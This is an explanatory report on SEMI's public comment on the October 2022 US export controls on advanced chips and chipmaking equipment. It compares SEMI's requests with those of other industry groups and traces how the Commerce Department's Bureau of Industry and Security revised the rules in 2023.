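# SEMI's response to the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

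## What did the October 2022 rule restrict, and who is SEMI?

SEMI is the international trade association for companies that design and make computer chips and for the companies that supply them with equipment and materials. On 31 January 2023 it filed a public comment on a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released on 7 October 2022. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. The rule restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and to the machines, parts and services that a factory needs to make them.

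A chip factory, or fab, coats a thin wafer of silicon or a similar material, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etches the pattern and deposits further layers. The process can take thousands of steps and two months. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), an overview from the American Society of International Law, reports that some chipmaking machines cost more than $100 million each. Only a handful of firms build the machines for the most advanced fabs. Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, ASML and ASM International are Dutch, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese.

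In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also made it hard for sellers to tell civilian orders from military ones, so BIS based its restrictions mostly on how advanced the technology was. Three weeks earlier, US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had described a wider aim, saying that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible."

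### The layers of the rule

The rule's narrowest restriction applies to a list of machines. BIS added entry 3B090 to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The entry covers eleven kinds of deposition equipment, which lays thin films of metal on a wafer. One kind fills openings less than 40 nanometres wide with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gaps. The entry also covers parts "specially designed" for these machines, and BIS put matching controls on the related software and technology. From 7 October, anyone sending these items to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS promised case-by-case review for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain favoured countries.

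The end-use control reaches much further, because it depends on where an item is going and not on whether the item is listed. It also took effect on 7 October. It applies to any item "subject to" US export rules, a category that takes in goods in the United States, US-made goods anywhere and some goods made abroad. A seller needs a licence for such an item if the seller knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at an advanced fab in China. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any one of these:

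| Type of chip | What it does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processes data | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| NAND memory | Stores data without power | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM memory | Holds the data a processor is working on | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |

Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat in it. A node is the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip.

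Three weeks after the rule's release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explained that each building counts as a separate fab. If a company ran a 14-nanometre line in one building and a 28-nanometre line in the next, the control would apply only to the first. A legal summary on JD Supra (2022) warned that suppliers would struggle to learn which building their products would go to. A seller of chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology who could not find out what a Chinese fab produced still needed a licence. BIS also required a licence for any US item that would be used to make chipmaking equipment in China, so the control targeted China's toolmakers as well as its fabs.

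From 12 October the rule also restricted what "US persons" could do. Congress had already allowed BIS to control their support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. BIS now gave notice that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as such support, even if the person could not tell what the chips were for. US persons are citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. The restriction concerns items not subject to US export rules, such as a machine that a Japanese company builds in Japan with its own technology. Without a licence, a US person may not ship such a machine to an advanced Chinese fab, authorise its shipment or service it there. BIS exempted clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, unless the person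 knows of a violation. Even so, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according to the American Society of International Law's overview.

The controls on chips and supercomputers followed on 21 October. They cover chips that combine connections of 600 gigabytes per second or more with high processing power. BIS measures that power by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers processed, and sets the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers meets it exactly. Computers that contain such chips also need a licence, as do many less advanced chips and components bound for a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system of at least 100 petaflops in double precision within a set volume.

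Few of the world's most advanced chips are made in American fabs, so BIS backed this layer with foreign direct product rules ("foreign product rules" for short). These apply US controls to goods made abroad if the goods, or the main equipment in the plant that made them, derive from certain US technology or software. BIS wrote one such rule for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened a third for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra licence requirements.

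The binding text of the rule for advanced chips lists only chips, computers, their components and the related technology, not chipmaking machines. But BIS's introduction describes the rule as if it covered some items used in chipmaking, and the American Society of International Law's overview also includes chipmaking equipment, so equipment makers had reason to read the rule closely.

### One order, two suppliers

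Suppose a US company has an order from a Chinese-owned fab that makes 14-nanometre logic chips. The fab wants an etching machine, a replacement valve for a machine it bought two years ago, and a visit from a service engineer.

The list covers eleven kinds of deposition equipment, so it does not include the etching machine. The end-use control still applies, because the machine is American and the seller knows what the fab makes. The company must apply for a licence and expect a refusal. The same applies to the valve, however ordinary it is. US export rules contain a standing exception for replacement parts, but BIS allowed no exceptions to the end-use control, so the company could no longer supply parts without a licence, even for a machine it had sold legally in 2020.

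The US-person restriction covers only items that are not subject to US export rules, so it doesn't cover the engineer's work on an American machine. The main obstacle to a routine visit is the end-use control on the parts, software and technical information the engineer would bring. If the fab asked the same engineer, a US citizen, to repair a Japanese machine, the US-person restriction would apply directly.

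In October 2022, a Dutch or Japanese company that built a comparable machine at home could sell it, ship the valve and send an engineer, as long as its own government did not object. The company had to keep US persons out of the deal and check the machine for American content, since a foreign machine with enough controlled US components falls under US rules. A machine derived from US technology also needed a licence if the company knew it would make parts for a Chinese supercomputer or for one of the 28 listed organisations. The company could still sell to a fab that made chips for other customers.

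That difference separates a unilateral control, which one country imposes without matching measures elsewhere, from a multilateral one, which the main supplier countries adopt together. The usual forum for multilateral controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 member states when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its 2015 and 2016 rules. Members agree on changes to common control lists by consensus, so each of them, including Russia, has a veto. They then write the changes into national law. BIS has long accepted the commercial case for acting together. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), it wrote that implementing the common lists gives US companies "a level playing field" with competitors in other member states.

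BIS described the new controls on chips and listed machines as unilateral, and committed to replacing them with multilateral controls if an international regime adopted any. The law firm Steptoe (2022) called it "quite unusual" for US rules to impose a licence requirement on a single country. Steptoe reported that BIS would press for the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but thought an agreement among a few chipmaking countries might be more realistic. By December 2022, the press was reporting that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to adopt their own controls.

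### Effect first, comments later

BIS issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments and which the agency may revise afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides a slower process for emerging technologies, with notice and a comment period. BIS declined to use it for chipmaking equipment, citing the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The Act also exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before regulating. BIS added a separate ground for exemption, that the rule served a military or foreign affairs function.

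The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the equipment controls to add few licence applications each year: about 50 for the listed machines, 25 for the fab end-use control and 5 for the US-person restriction. It expected 1,600 for advanced chips. These figures are a poor measure of the trade at stake, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply.

Comments were originally due on 12 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security later moved the deadline to 31 January 2023 to give commenters more time to review the rule and benefit from its briefings. It made a first change before the comment period closed, extending the controls to Macau on 17 January, according to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023).

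On 2 November, Thea Rozman Kendler, an Assistant Secretary of Commerce, explained that the rule was based on security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations," as the law firm Pillsbury (2022) reported. This suggested that complaints about lost sales were unlikely to persuade the government unless companies explained how those losses harmed security. SEMI had been making that argument since at least 2020.

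### SEMI and the etching ruling

SEMI once stood for Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International. In August 2020 it had more than 2,400 member companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research are its best-known US equipment makers, but its membership is international and has included Chinese toolmakers. If a US control stops Applied Materials from filling an order, another SEMI member may get it. SEMI therefore lobbies for more than American industry, but it does represent companies that want to sell to China, which is a reason to test its claims.

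Its central idea, foreign availability, is part of US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* defines "foreign available" as available outside the United States. The full test is stricter and requires that a non-US source can in fact supply the item, in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality, so that the US control can no longer achieve its purpose.

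SEMI used that test on 16 July 2014, when it petitioned BIS about anisotropic plasma dry etching equipment, machines that use ionised gas to cut straight down into a wafer. The Wassenaar list then covered these machines, and US companies needed a licence to send them to China. SEMI argued that a Chinese company already made machines just as good. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened the inquiry on 8 September and set the technical standard the Chinese machines had to meet, which was producing features of 65 nanometres or less with little variation across the wafer. BIS officials then went to China and visited a manufacturer of such machines and a fab that used one.

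The Federal Register (2015) published the ruling on 9 February 2015. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security found that Chinese etching machines of comparable quality were available in sufficient quantity, and that keeping the control would be ineffective. In an announcement carried by the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor as *SEMI Wins Semiconductor Etch Equipment Export Control Ruling*, SEMI called the inquiry the first of its kind in more than 20 years. SEMI credited the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, a member company, with helping to confirm that the machines existed.

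BIS began easing the control in May 2015, when it made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. The Wassenaar members dropped the control that December, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) removed it from the US list on 20 September 2016. The etching machine in the example above was therefore unlisted in October 2022, so BIS needed an end-use control to stop its export.

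The ruling is a precedent for SEMI's argument, since BIS accepted it after looking at machines on site, but a narrow one. The rival supplier was in China, and the 65-nanometre threshold was several generations behind the 16/14-nanometre threshold of 2022. A finding that China could make the older kind of tool does not establish whether Dutch or Japanese firms could replace American machines in an advanced fab. There was also a procedural obstacle, because BIS describes foreign availability assessments as reviews of items controlled for national security reasons, and it placed the deposition machines of 2022 under a different heading, "regional stability."

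### What SEMI had already said

By 2020 the dispute had moved to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In May and August of that year the Trump administration tightened a foreign product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with US tools and software. SEMI (2020) responded on 24 August. It recognised that export controls have a role in protecting national security but argued that these controls would damage it. Foreign customers would see American suppliers as unreliable and design US technology out of their factories. Sales abroad pay for much of US toolmakers' research and development, so lower sales would mean less research and, in time, a smaller technological lead.

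SEMI said the May rules, which it called relatively narrow, had already cost $17 million in sales of US goods to firms unrelated to Huawei. This was the only figure it gave, and it did not break it down by company or product. The sum is small in an industry where a single machine can cost more than a hundred million dollars. It is better evidence that unrelated buyers were starting to back away than that the rules had done serious harm.

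On 25 January 2021 SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, wrote to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's nominee for Commerce Secretary. According to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China* (2021), Manocha said that foreign competitors were marketing their goods as "free from U.S. export controls," and that licensing delays amounted to refusals. He proposed common objectives with countries such as the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. This was a call for a plurilateral regime, a smaller form of multilateral control limited to the few countries that make the technology.

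SEMI's *multilateral export controls*, a post about the letter, describes an appendix of charts on the main types of chipmaking equipment and materials. SEMI found "competitive alternatives" outside the United States for nearly all of them. This claim is broader than the one BIS checked in 2014, and it rests on SEMI's own market survey, with no official test of quality or quantity. If the charts were right, a unilateral control would fail for most equipment but could have some effect on the few items with no foreign equivalent.

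Manocha also complained that the previous administration had imposed several unilateral controls with little or no chance for industry to comment. One of them had accidentally covered some foreign-made production and test equipment. He asked Commerce to review its recent policies and publish a Notice of Inquiry so that companies could put their views on the record. Twenty months later, BIS again put a major unilateral rule into force before inviting comments, and SEMI submitted its response on the last day of the extended comment period.

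## What did SEMI ask for, and who stood with it?

Four days before SEMI filed its comment, the US government seemed to have won the allied support SEMI had sought since 2021. At a meeting with the United States on 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). The three governments did not publish the terms. ASML said the agreement was not final, it would cover advanced lithography tools among other technology, and new restrictions would take months to put in place, according to Tech Wire Asia's *The US-Japan-Netherlands chip export restrictions are leaving China uneasy*.

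SEMI welcomed the agreement but doubted that it would go far enough. Freifeld (2023), in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China*, reported on SEMI's comment for Reuters the day after it was dated. The story gives SEMI's main argument and two proposed remedies, with a few quotations from the comment, which Freifeld calls lengthy. It does not mention any request for clearer rules, though SEMI may have made one.

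### Lost sales and working fabs

SEMI's argument was partly commercial. It said US equipment companies had been losing market share in China for two years because Chinese customers expected new curbs. The losses sped up after October 2022, and some firms reportedly saw a 20% decline in market share in recent months. SEMI warned that unilateral controls would divert billions of dollars in sales to companies in countries that the US rule did not bind.

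The 20% figure is hard to use. Freifeld gives no company, product or exact period for it, and does not say whether it means 20% or 20 percentage points. For a company with 30% of the market, the first would mean a fall to 24% and the second a fall to 10%. The rule stopped American companies from supplying advanced fabs, so some loss was bound to follow. The figure would support SEMI's case only if there were evidence that foreign rivals made those sales instead. The two years of earlier losses began well before the rule, and China's efforts to build up its own toolmakers could explain some of them.

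Some evidence suggested that rivals expected to gain. Clete Willems, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, told a committee of the House of Representatives on 7 February that Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the rule would help their business in China. US companies had reported substantial harm. WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* carried the testimony. These were companies' forecasts, and American firms had a reason to stress the damage.

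SEMI also made a security argument. It wrote that China could go on making advanced chips with the machines it already had, Chinese-made machines and other items that no government controlled, and that engineers who were not US persons could supply the know-how and services. Chipmaking machines need parts and regular maintenance throughout their lives. If an American engineer leaves a Chinese fab, a Japanese or Chinese engineer may be able to take over. The replacement will find it easier to maintain a Japanese machine than an American one, because the American maker holds the software, the technical data and many of the parts.

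Both parts of the argument depend on how good the substitutes are. If Tokyo Electron can supply an etching machine as good as Lam Research's, Lam loses the order and the Chinese fab is barely affected. If nobody outside the United States can, Lam still loses the order, but the control works as the government intended. SEMI's case is therefore stronger for some machines than for others, and it can't be judged from a figure for the whole market.

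### Why a list of machines might not be enough

SEMI said allied restrictions on specific tools would be "largely ineffective" unless the allies also agreed to broader controls on the Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. It also wanted the allies to restrict their engineers and other personnel.

The order from the 14-nanometre fab in the previous section shows why. If Japan restricted only advanced lithography machines and a few kinds of deposition machine, a Japanese company could still supply the etching machine, the valve and the engineer, while the American company would expect a refusal. Japan would have formally joined the US effort, but its controls would not affect this order.

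Willems told the committee that "nothing short of parity" with the US rules would do, and he identified three gaps that a list could leave. Without controls on people, Chinese companies could hire staff away from Dutch and Japanese firms. Without a catch-all control on advanced fabs, the rules would fall behind as toolmakers developed new machines. And if the allies did not restrict re-exports, Chinese buyers could get the machines through third countries.

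That goes too far for lithography. Japan and the Netherlands were the only producers of competitive lithography machines (Horwitz, 2023, *Chinese chip trade group opposes export controls from U.S., Netherlands, Japan*). ASML had already stopped selling China its most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, Nikon and Canon made deep ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers use for less advanced chips. A fab that cannot buy a suitable lithography machine cannot expand advanced production, however many etching machines it can get. Even a short list of allied controls could therefore slow the growth of new capacity. It would have much less effect on fabs that already had their lithography machines, and SEMI's argument fits those fabs best.

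### Match the controls or relax them

SEMI proposed two ways to close the gap. The allies could adopt controls as broad as the American ones, covering advanced fabs as a whole and the people who support them. If their controls were weaker, the United States should license more equipment for Chinese customers without military ties, after taking foreign availability into account.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, had made nearly the same two requests in its comment of 13 January. It argued that the allies already had some of the legal powers they needed (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023). Since the early 1990s, the United States and its allies had been creating "catch-all" controls on activities that support weapons of mass destruction, even when the goods involved are on no list. Dutch and Japanese law also lets the government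 tell a company that a particular activity needs a licence. But a commercial chip fab is not closely connected to a weapons programme, so the allies would have had to stretch those powers much as BIS had stretched its own in October.

SEMI's fallback request, licences for customers without military ties, conflicted with the government's reasons for the rule. It would bring back the distinction between civilian and military orders, which BIS had judged too hard for sellers to draw. It would also do little for Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, since a civilian fab that masters an advanced process also narrows the lead.

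SEMI's best reply is that a refusal achieves nothing if the customer can buy an equally good machine in Japan. SIA spelled out the conditions more fully than Reuters's account of SEMI's comment does, proposing a temporary policy, limited to civil uses, for goods and services "readily available from non-U.S. providers, in both quantity and quality". That is close to the test BIS applied to etching machines in 2015, but SIA's proposal would have required officials to assess many more kinds of machine quickly.

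The two remedies also conflict. Issuing the extra licences during the talks would have weakened the US case for stricter allied controls, because US officials would have found it hard to ask Japan to turn away a Chinese customer that Lam Research was free to supply.

### Free trade and SEMI's other members

SEMI's January 2023 call for more governments to restrict trade fits poorly with its description of free trade as its cornerstone, but fits better with its policy on export controls. SEMI holds that controls should be narrow and "applied multilaterally to minimize global market distortions". In other comments to the Commerce Department, SEMI argued against imposing controls before other countries had agreed to them, and preferred targeted restrictions on end uses or end users to restrictions on a whole technology. The January request is consistent with SEMI's preference for acting together,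 but less so with its preference for narrow controls, because the US end-use control could stop even an ordinary valve from reaching an advanced fab.

The harder problem was SEMI's membership, which included more than 2,500 companies around the world. Its leadership also included people from foreign firms. SEMI (2023) announced that an executive from Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary and another from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had joined its North America Advisory Board on 22 February. SEMI's first remedy would have Japan stop Tokyo Electron from filling some Chinese orders, and its second would let American companies compete for those orders again. Either would help US toolmakers against their Japanese rivals.

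John Cooney, SEMI's vice president for global advocacy and public policy, defended the filing in *SEMI Focus on Public Policy* on 3 February (Cooney 2023). He wrote that SEMI was "pro-supply chain, pro-industry and country neutral" and opposed unilateral actions that ignored the global nature of chipmaking. Governments often asked SEMI for the views of companies in their regions, and Cooney described the filing as a way of passing on "observations and opinions". He denied that it was "a deviation or reversal" from SEMI's belief in free trade and cross-border cooperation.

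Cooney did not say what prompted the statement. The likely cause is the Reuters story published two days earlier, under a headline about allied curbs that might not be "tough enough", though the timing is the only evidence for this.

The defence is only partly convincing. SEMI had opposed unilateral controls for years and had already proposed common objectives with allied governments, so the filing was consistent with its earlier position on that point. But SEMI did more than pass on members' opinions. According to Freifeld, it said the allies needed to restrict their engineers and that the United States should grant more licences if they did not. Cooney's statement doesn't explain how a country-neutral association chose remedies that would reduce some of its own members' sales.

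### What the other associations wanted

SIA said its members accounted for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. China was their largest single market, with 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. A third group, the US-China Business Council, represented nearly 280 American companies in many industries that do business with China. It also filed on 13 January, in *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). All three groups accepted that export controls have a place in national security and wanted US allies to adopt controls too, but they differed on most of the details.

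| Request | SEMI, as reported by Freifeld | Semiconductor Industry Association | US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied agreement | Yes, on advanced fabs and personnel | Yes, on end uses and personnel | Yes, in general terms |
| More US licences if allies hold back | Yes, for customers without military ties | Yes, for civil uses where substitutes exist | No |
| Proposed rules before binding ones | Not reported | Yes, with time to prepare | Partly: advance disclosure of changes |
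| List of covered fabs | Not reported | Yes, a complete one if possible | Yes |
| General licence for multinational fabs in China | Not reported | Yes, for at least two years | No |
| Simpler or clearer rules | Not reported | Yes, both | Yes, mainly clearer definitions |

SIA warned that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon imposed similar controls. It also pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation when using end-use controls. The Act doesn't require the President to obtain that cooperation, and SIA acknowledged that the administration was seeking it.

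SIA also explained that foreign product rules could become less effective because they give foreign makers a reason to replace the American technology, software and equipment that bring their products under US control. It admitted that the speed would vary widely, since companies could replace some items "overnight" while others would take many years. SIA was more careful here than SEMI had been in its 2020 warning over Huawei, and it allowed that a unilateral control could work for quite a long time.

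The request for a list of fabs arose because suppliers can have trouble finding out what a fab produces. A valve maker, for example, may sell to a distributor, which sells to a toolmaker, which sells to the fab. Two exporters can also investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions, and the more cautious one then loses the business. SIA pointed out that BIS had already published a list of military end users for a similar rule. In January 2024 a BIS official named Mooney called the request one of the "most common comments" on the 2022 controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Less Unintended Effects From Chip Controls* (2024).

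With a complete list, though, a fab that moved to a more advanced process would escape the control until BIS noticed and added it. SIA accepted that BIS would have to keep updating the list, and the Business Council expected the number of covered fabs to grow as Chinese companies opened more production lines below 14 nanometres.

Only SIA asked for the general licence. The press had reported that BIS sent private letters to four multinational companies with fabs in China, allowing supplies to continue for a year. SIA welcomed this but said suppliers could not be sure what the letters permitted, and a year was too short in an industry that plans several years ahead. It asked for a public licence lasting at least two years and a long-term policy for these fabs.

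SIA complained about the complexity of the rules, counting nine types of foreign product rule. It said foreign companies that could not follow them were avoiding American parts altogether, even where no control applied, and that this might do more damage than the rules themselves. It also said other companies would misunderstand the rules and break them by accident. SIA gave no figures for either effect. In the Business Council's 2022 member survey, 45% of respondents had lost sales because customers doubted that supplies would continue, but the survey covered US-China trade tensions in general, so it does not measure the effect of the October rule.

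The Business Council mostly wanted BIS to define terms, including "facility", "support", "production", "servicing" and "facilitation". It asked whether a US person who processed a payment was supporting a fab, and whether a design office was part of one. "Support" included shipping, but freight companies handled goods without knowing their technical details. The Council also wanted a way for ordinary chip production to continue in a building that housed an advanced line. SIA asked BIS similar questions, including whether a separate workshop that makes masks, the patterned plates used in lithography, counted as a fab.

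SIA and the Business Council probably shared some text, because both used almost identical sentences to ask BIS for more clarity on end-use declarations or other methods to "instill confidence on the part of the customer regarding compliance". One group may have borrowed from the other, or a company that belonged to both may have supplied the wording. The overlap does not prove a joint campaign, and it does not involve SEMI. SEMI's remedies may resemble SIA's simply because American toolmakers and chipmakers had much the same problem with a unilateral rule.

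### Why the government went first

SIA wanted BIS to publish major rules as proposals, take comments and then give companies time to prepare. It argued that BIS could have avoided much of the confusion by seeking comments first. SIA understood that BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees, but too hurriedly to catch mistakes. Chip controls aimed at China had been a leading example in the hearings that led Congress to create the slower process BIS declined to use.

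The government put more weight on speed. Allen and Benson (2023), in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, called the decision to act alone "a major diplomatic gamble". They wrote that the United States had consulted key allies while designing the controls, but that China's chip and AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. The administration therefore acted before any other country had committed to follow.

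The Wassenaar Arrangement could not have adopted the new controls without Russia's consent, and they were also an odd fit for it. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* contrasts controls that respond to strategic threats from particular countries with older multilateral controls, which apply regardless of country and focus on items more directly linked to weapons. SIA also did not address the risk that Chinese fabs could use the comment period on a public proposal to order as many machines as possible. The preparation time SIA wanted would have given them longer to do so.

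The January agreement suggests that the gamble was working, since the Netherlands and Japan, the two most important foreign suppliers, had agreed to join the United States less than four months after it acted alone. SEMI had objected that they might join only in part, and it was right about personnel. In December 2023, Mary Thornton of SIA was still complaining that Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict support for advanced fabs as the US rule did, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* (2023).

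### The Chinese association's reply

The China Semiconductor Industry Association objected to allied controls of any kind. The state-backed group had 744 members, according to Communications Today's *China trade group warns US-led chip export controls threaten whole industry*. On 15 February it said the reported agreement would seriously harm China's chip industry, damage the global economy and hurt consumers in the long term. It also opposed any attempt to shut China out of the global industry and free competition.

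The association's own English version was milder than the Chinese. In English, the association warned that "inappropriate intervention by government and authorities can cause disruption to our industry". Jin translated the Chinese in *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls* as a warning that tearing apart the global industrial system would do "immeasurable harm" to people around the world. Jin thought the association was trying to rally Chinese companies while sounding calmer abroad, but acknowledged that the translation might just have been careless.

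SEMI and the Chinese association both appealed to free trade, but SEMI wanted broader allied controls so that American companies would not bear the cost alone, while the Chinese association wanted no allied controls. The Chinese association also asked the Chinese government to support the China business of foreign companies that defended globalisation. That request gave SEMI's members a reason to be careful about how Chinese customers saw the January filing.

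The Chinese statement also gives some reason to doubt SEMI's claim that a limited allied agreement would be largely ineffective. The Chinese association expected serious harm from new equipment controls before anyone outside the three governments knew how broad they would be. It had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since it hoped to deter the Dutch and Japanese governments. But China depended on those two countries for lithography machines, and on that point the association's fear was more plausible than SEMI's dismissal.

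## What did the government change, and what has SEMI asked for since?

BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them on 17 October 2023, when it released two new interim final rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment. In the equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied to the points about equipment under 63 topics, without naming the commenters. Several of the requests resemble SEMI's, but SIA and other groups made similar ones, so the rule does not show whether SEMI's filing caused any of the changes.

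BIS delayed most of the new equipment rule until 17 November and invited comments until 18 December. Companies had more warning than in 2022, but the rule still took effect a month before comments were due.

### Where BIS gave ground

Many commenters said BIS should have gotten other countries to agree before acting, because foreign machines outside US control would undercut the rule. BIS replied that it was still seeking agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that the law allowed it to act first if national security required. It did not withdraw any controls because of this objection.

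The government moved the listed machines out of entry 3B090, which it had created in 2022, and into two older entries. It also added national security to its reasons for controlling them, which in principle removed the procedural obstacle to SEMI filing a new foreign availability petition.

The change closest to SEMI's proposals was in how BIS reviews licence applications. One commenter asked BIS to take account of the item involved instead of usually refusing. BIS introduced a presumption of approval where a foreign-made item outside US rules is available and "performs the same function" as the American one. It extended the same presumption to customers headquartered in the United States or certain favoured countries, unless they are majority-owned by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

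SEMI had asked for more licences where foreign rivals could supply the goods, though only for customers without military ties. BIS's test for whether rivals can supply them is looser than the one it applied to etching machines in 2015, since its reply mentions function but not quantity or quality. An American company must still apply and wait for a decision, while a foreign rival may be free to ship at once. BIS pointed out that companies can apply before they have an order, and that licences generally last four years.

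BIS also corrected parts of the equipment list. It narrowed an entry on a type of tungsten deposition after one commenter explained that chipmakers had used it for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nanometres and above. It dropped another entry, which covered machines common in 65-nanometre fabs. In many entries it replaced "capable of" with "designed for", so that a machine no longer needs a licence merely because someone could adapt it to advanced work. It rejected the wording that commenters proposed for two other entries.

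A commenter on the US-person restriction noted that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS responded by exempting companies headquartered in the United States or the favoured countries, which include Japan and the Netherlands, again unless a company from an arms-embargoed country owns a majority. The American engineer in the earlier example could now repair a Japanese company's machine at the 14-nanometre fab if employed by that company.

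SEMI had wanted the allies to restrict their engineers as the United States did. BIS instead reduced the difference by relaxing the US restriction. This probably benefited Tokyo Electron and ASML, among others, because they could use American staff in China again.

### Clearer terms, but no complete list of fabs

Companies had complained that they could not tell which chips counted as advanced. BIS kept its thresholds but put them in a single definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits". It tied the term "technology node" to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap and set out how to calculate the half-pitch of a DRAM chip. It also added to the rule an exemption it had announced in January 2023 for testing, assembly and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level.

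BIS defined "facilitating" a shipment as making it easier "by helping to bring about" the shipment. One commenter had listed eight activities and asked which counted as facilitating. BIS said five did not, including invoicing, collecting payments and computer support, as long as clerical staff were only carrying out someone else's decision. An American manager who decides on such shipments may still need a licence. For freight companies, the restricted acts are delivering an item and authorising its delivery.

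The request for a list of covered fabs had less success. BIS said it generally shared industry's preference for naming companies on the Entity List and promised to add more, but it would not make the list exhaustive. Exporters therefore still have to investigate customers who are not on it, and equipment sellers still need a licence if they cannot find out what a fab makes. BIS acknowledged the difficulty and said the controls would have less effect on Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities.

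### Screws, valves and Chinese toolmakers

Suppliers objected that the 2022 control on toolmaking in China covered even ordinary screws and tubing, and warned that they would lose long-held positions to foreign competitors. BIS agreed that the control was "overbroad" and narrowed it to items on the Commerce Control List that are used to make front-end equipment, the machines that build circuits on the wafer.

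BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2025, which let companies from the United States and the favoured countries continue having less sensitive parts made in China. Commenters had asked for something longer than BIS's one-year private letters. The new licence lasted just over two years and covered toolmakers' suppliers. BIS told other companies, including those with fabs, to apply for individual licences or amend their existing authorisations.

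Commenters also asked BIS to exempt the production of machines for older chips, and BIS refused. It argued that a Chinese toolmaking industry would weaken the controls on advanced fabs, because China could then use its own machines in place of the foreign ones it couldn't buy. Many front-end machines work for both old and new chips, so an exemption based on the age of the chip would have been hard to limit to older chips.

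The toolmaking control does not cover spare parts for finished machines. An American supplier can send a valve to a fab that it knows makes only older chips. The valve in the earlier example still needs a licence because it was going to a 14-nanometre fab, which falls under the separate control on advanced fabs. BIS changed little about the ordinary maintenance that SEMI said foreign suppliers could take over, except for the possible presumption of approval.

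### What BIS tightened

The same rule added many machines to the control list, including those for growing crystal layers, etching, wet chemical processing and lithography, as well as new kinds of deposition equipment. The controls on listed machines had applied to China and Macau, and BIS extended them to all countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

BIS put etching machines back in the entry that SEMI's petition had helped remove them from. The new controls cover more advanced machines, including some that remove material almost one layer of atoms at a time. BIS wrote that such equipment was available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China does not belong to, so the 2015 ruling would not apply to it. That doesn't answer SEMI's January 2023 objection, which was about suppliers in member countries such as Japan.

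BIS listed immersion lithography machines in two groups, according to how accurately they align one layer of a chip with the next. The more precise group has an error of no more than 1.5 nanometres, and the less precise group an error of up to 2.4. According to slides from SEMI (2026), US rules normally apply to a foreign-made item bound for most countries, including China, only if controlled American content exceeds 25%. BIS cut that threshold to zero for the less precise machines, so a single controlled American component could bring a Dutch machine under US rules. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country already controls, so an ally could keep making these export decisions itself by adopting its own control. The US has offered allies the same arrangement several times since.

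### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

Japan's trade ministry began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring them for advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition machines on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target. In September 2024 the Netherlands added two older ASML immersion models, which the United States had been controlling through its zero threshold for US content.

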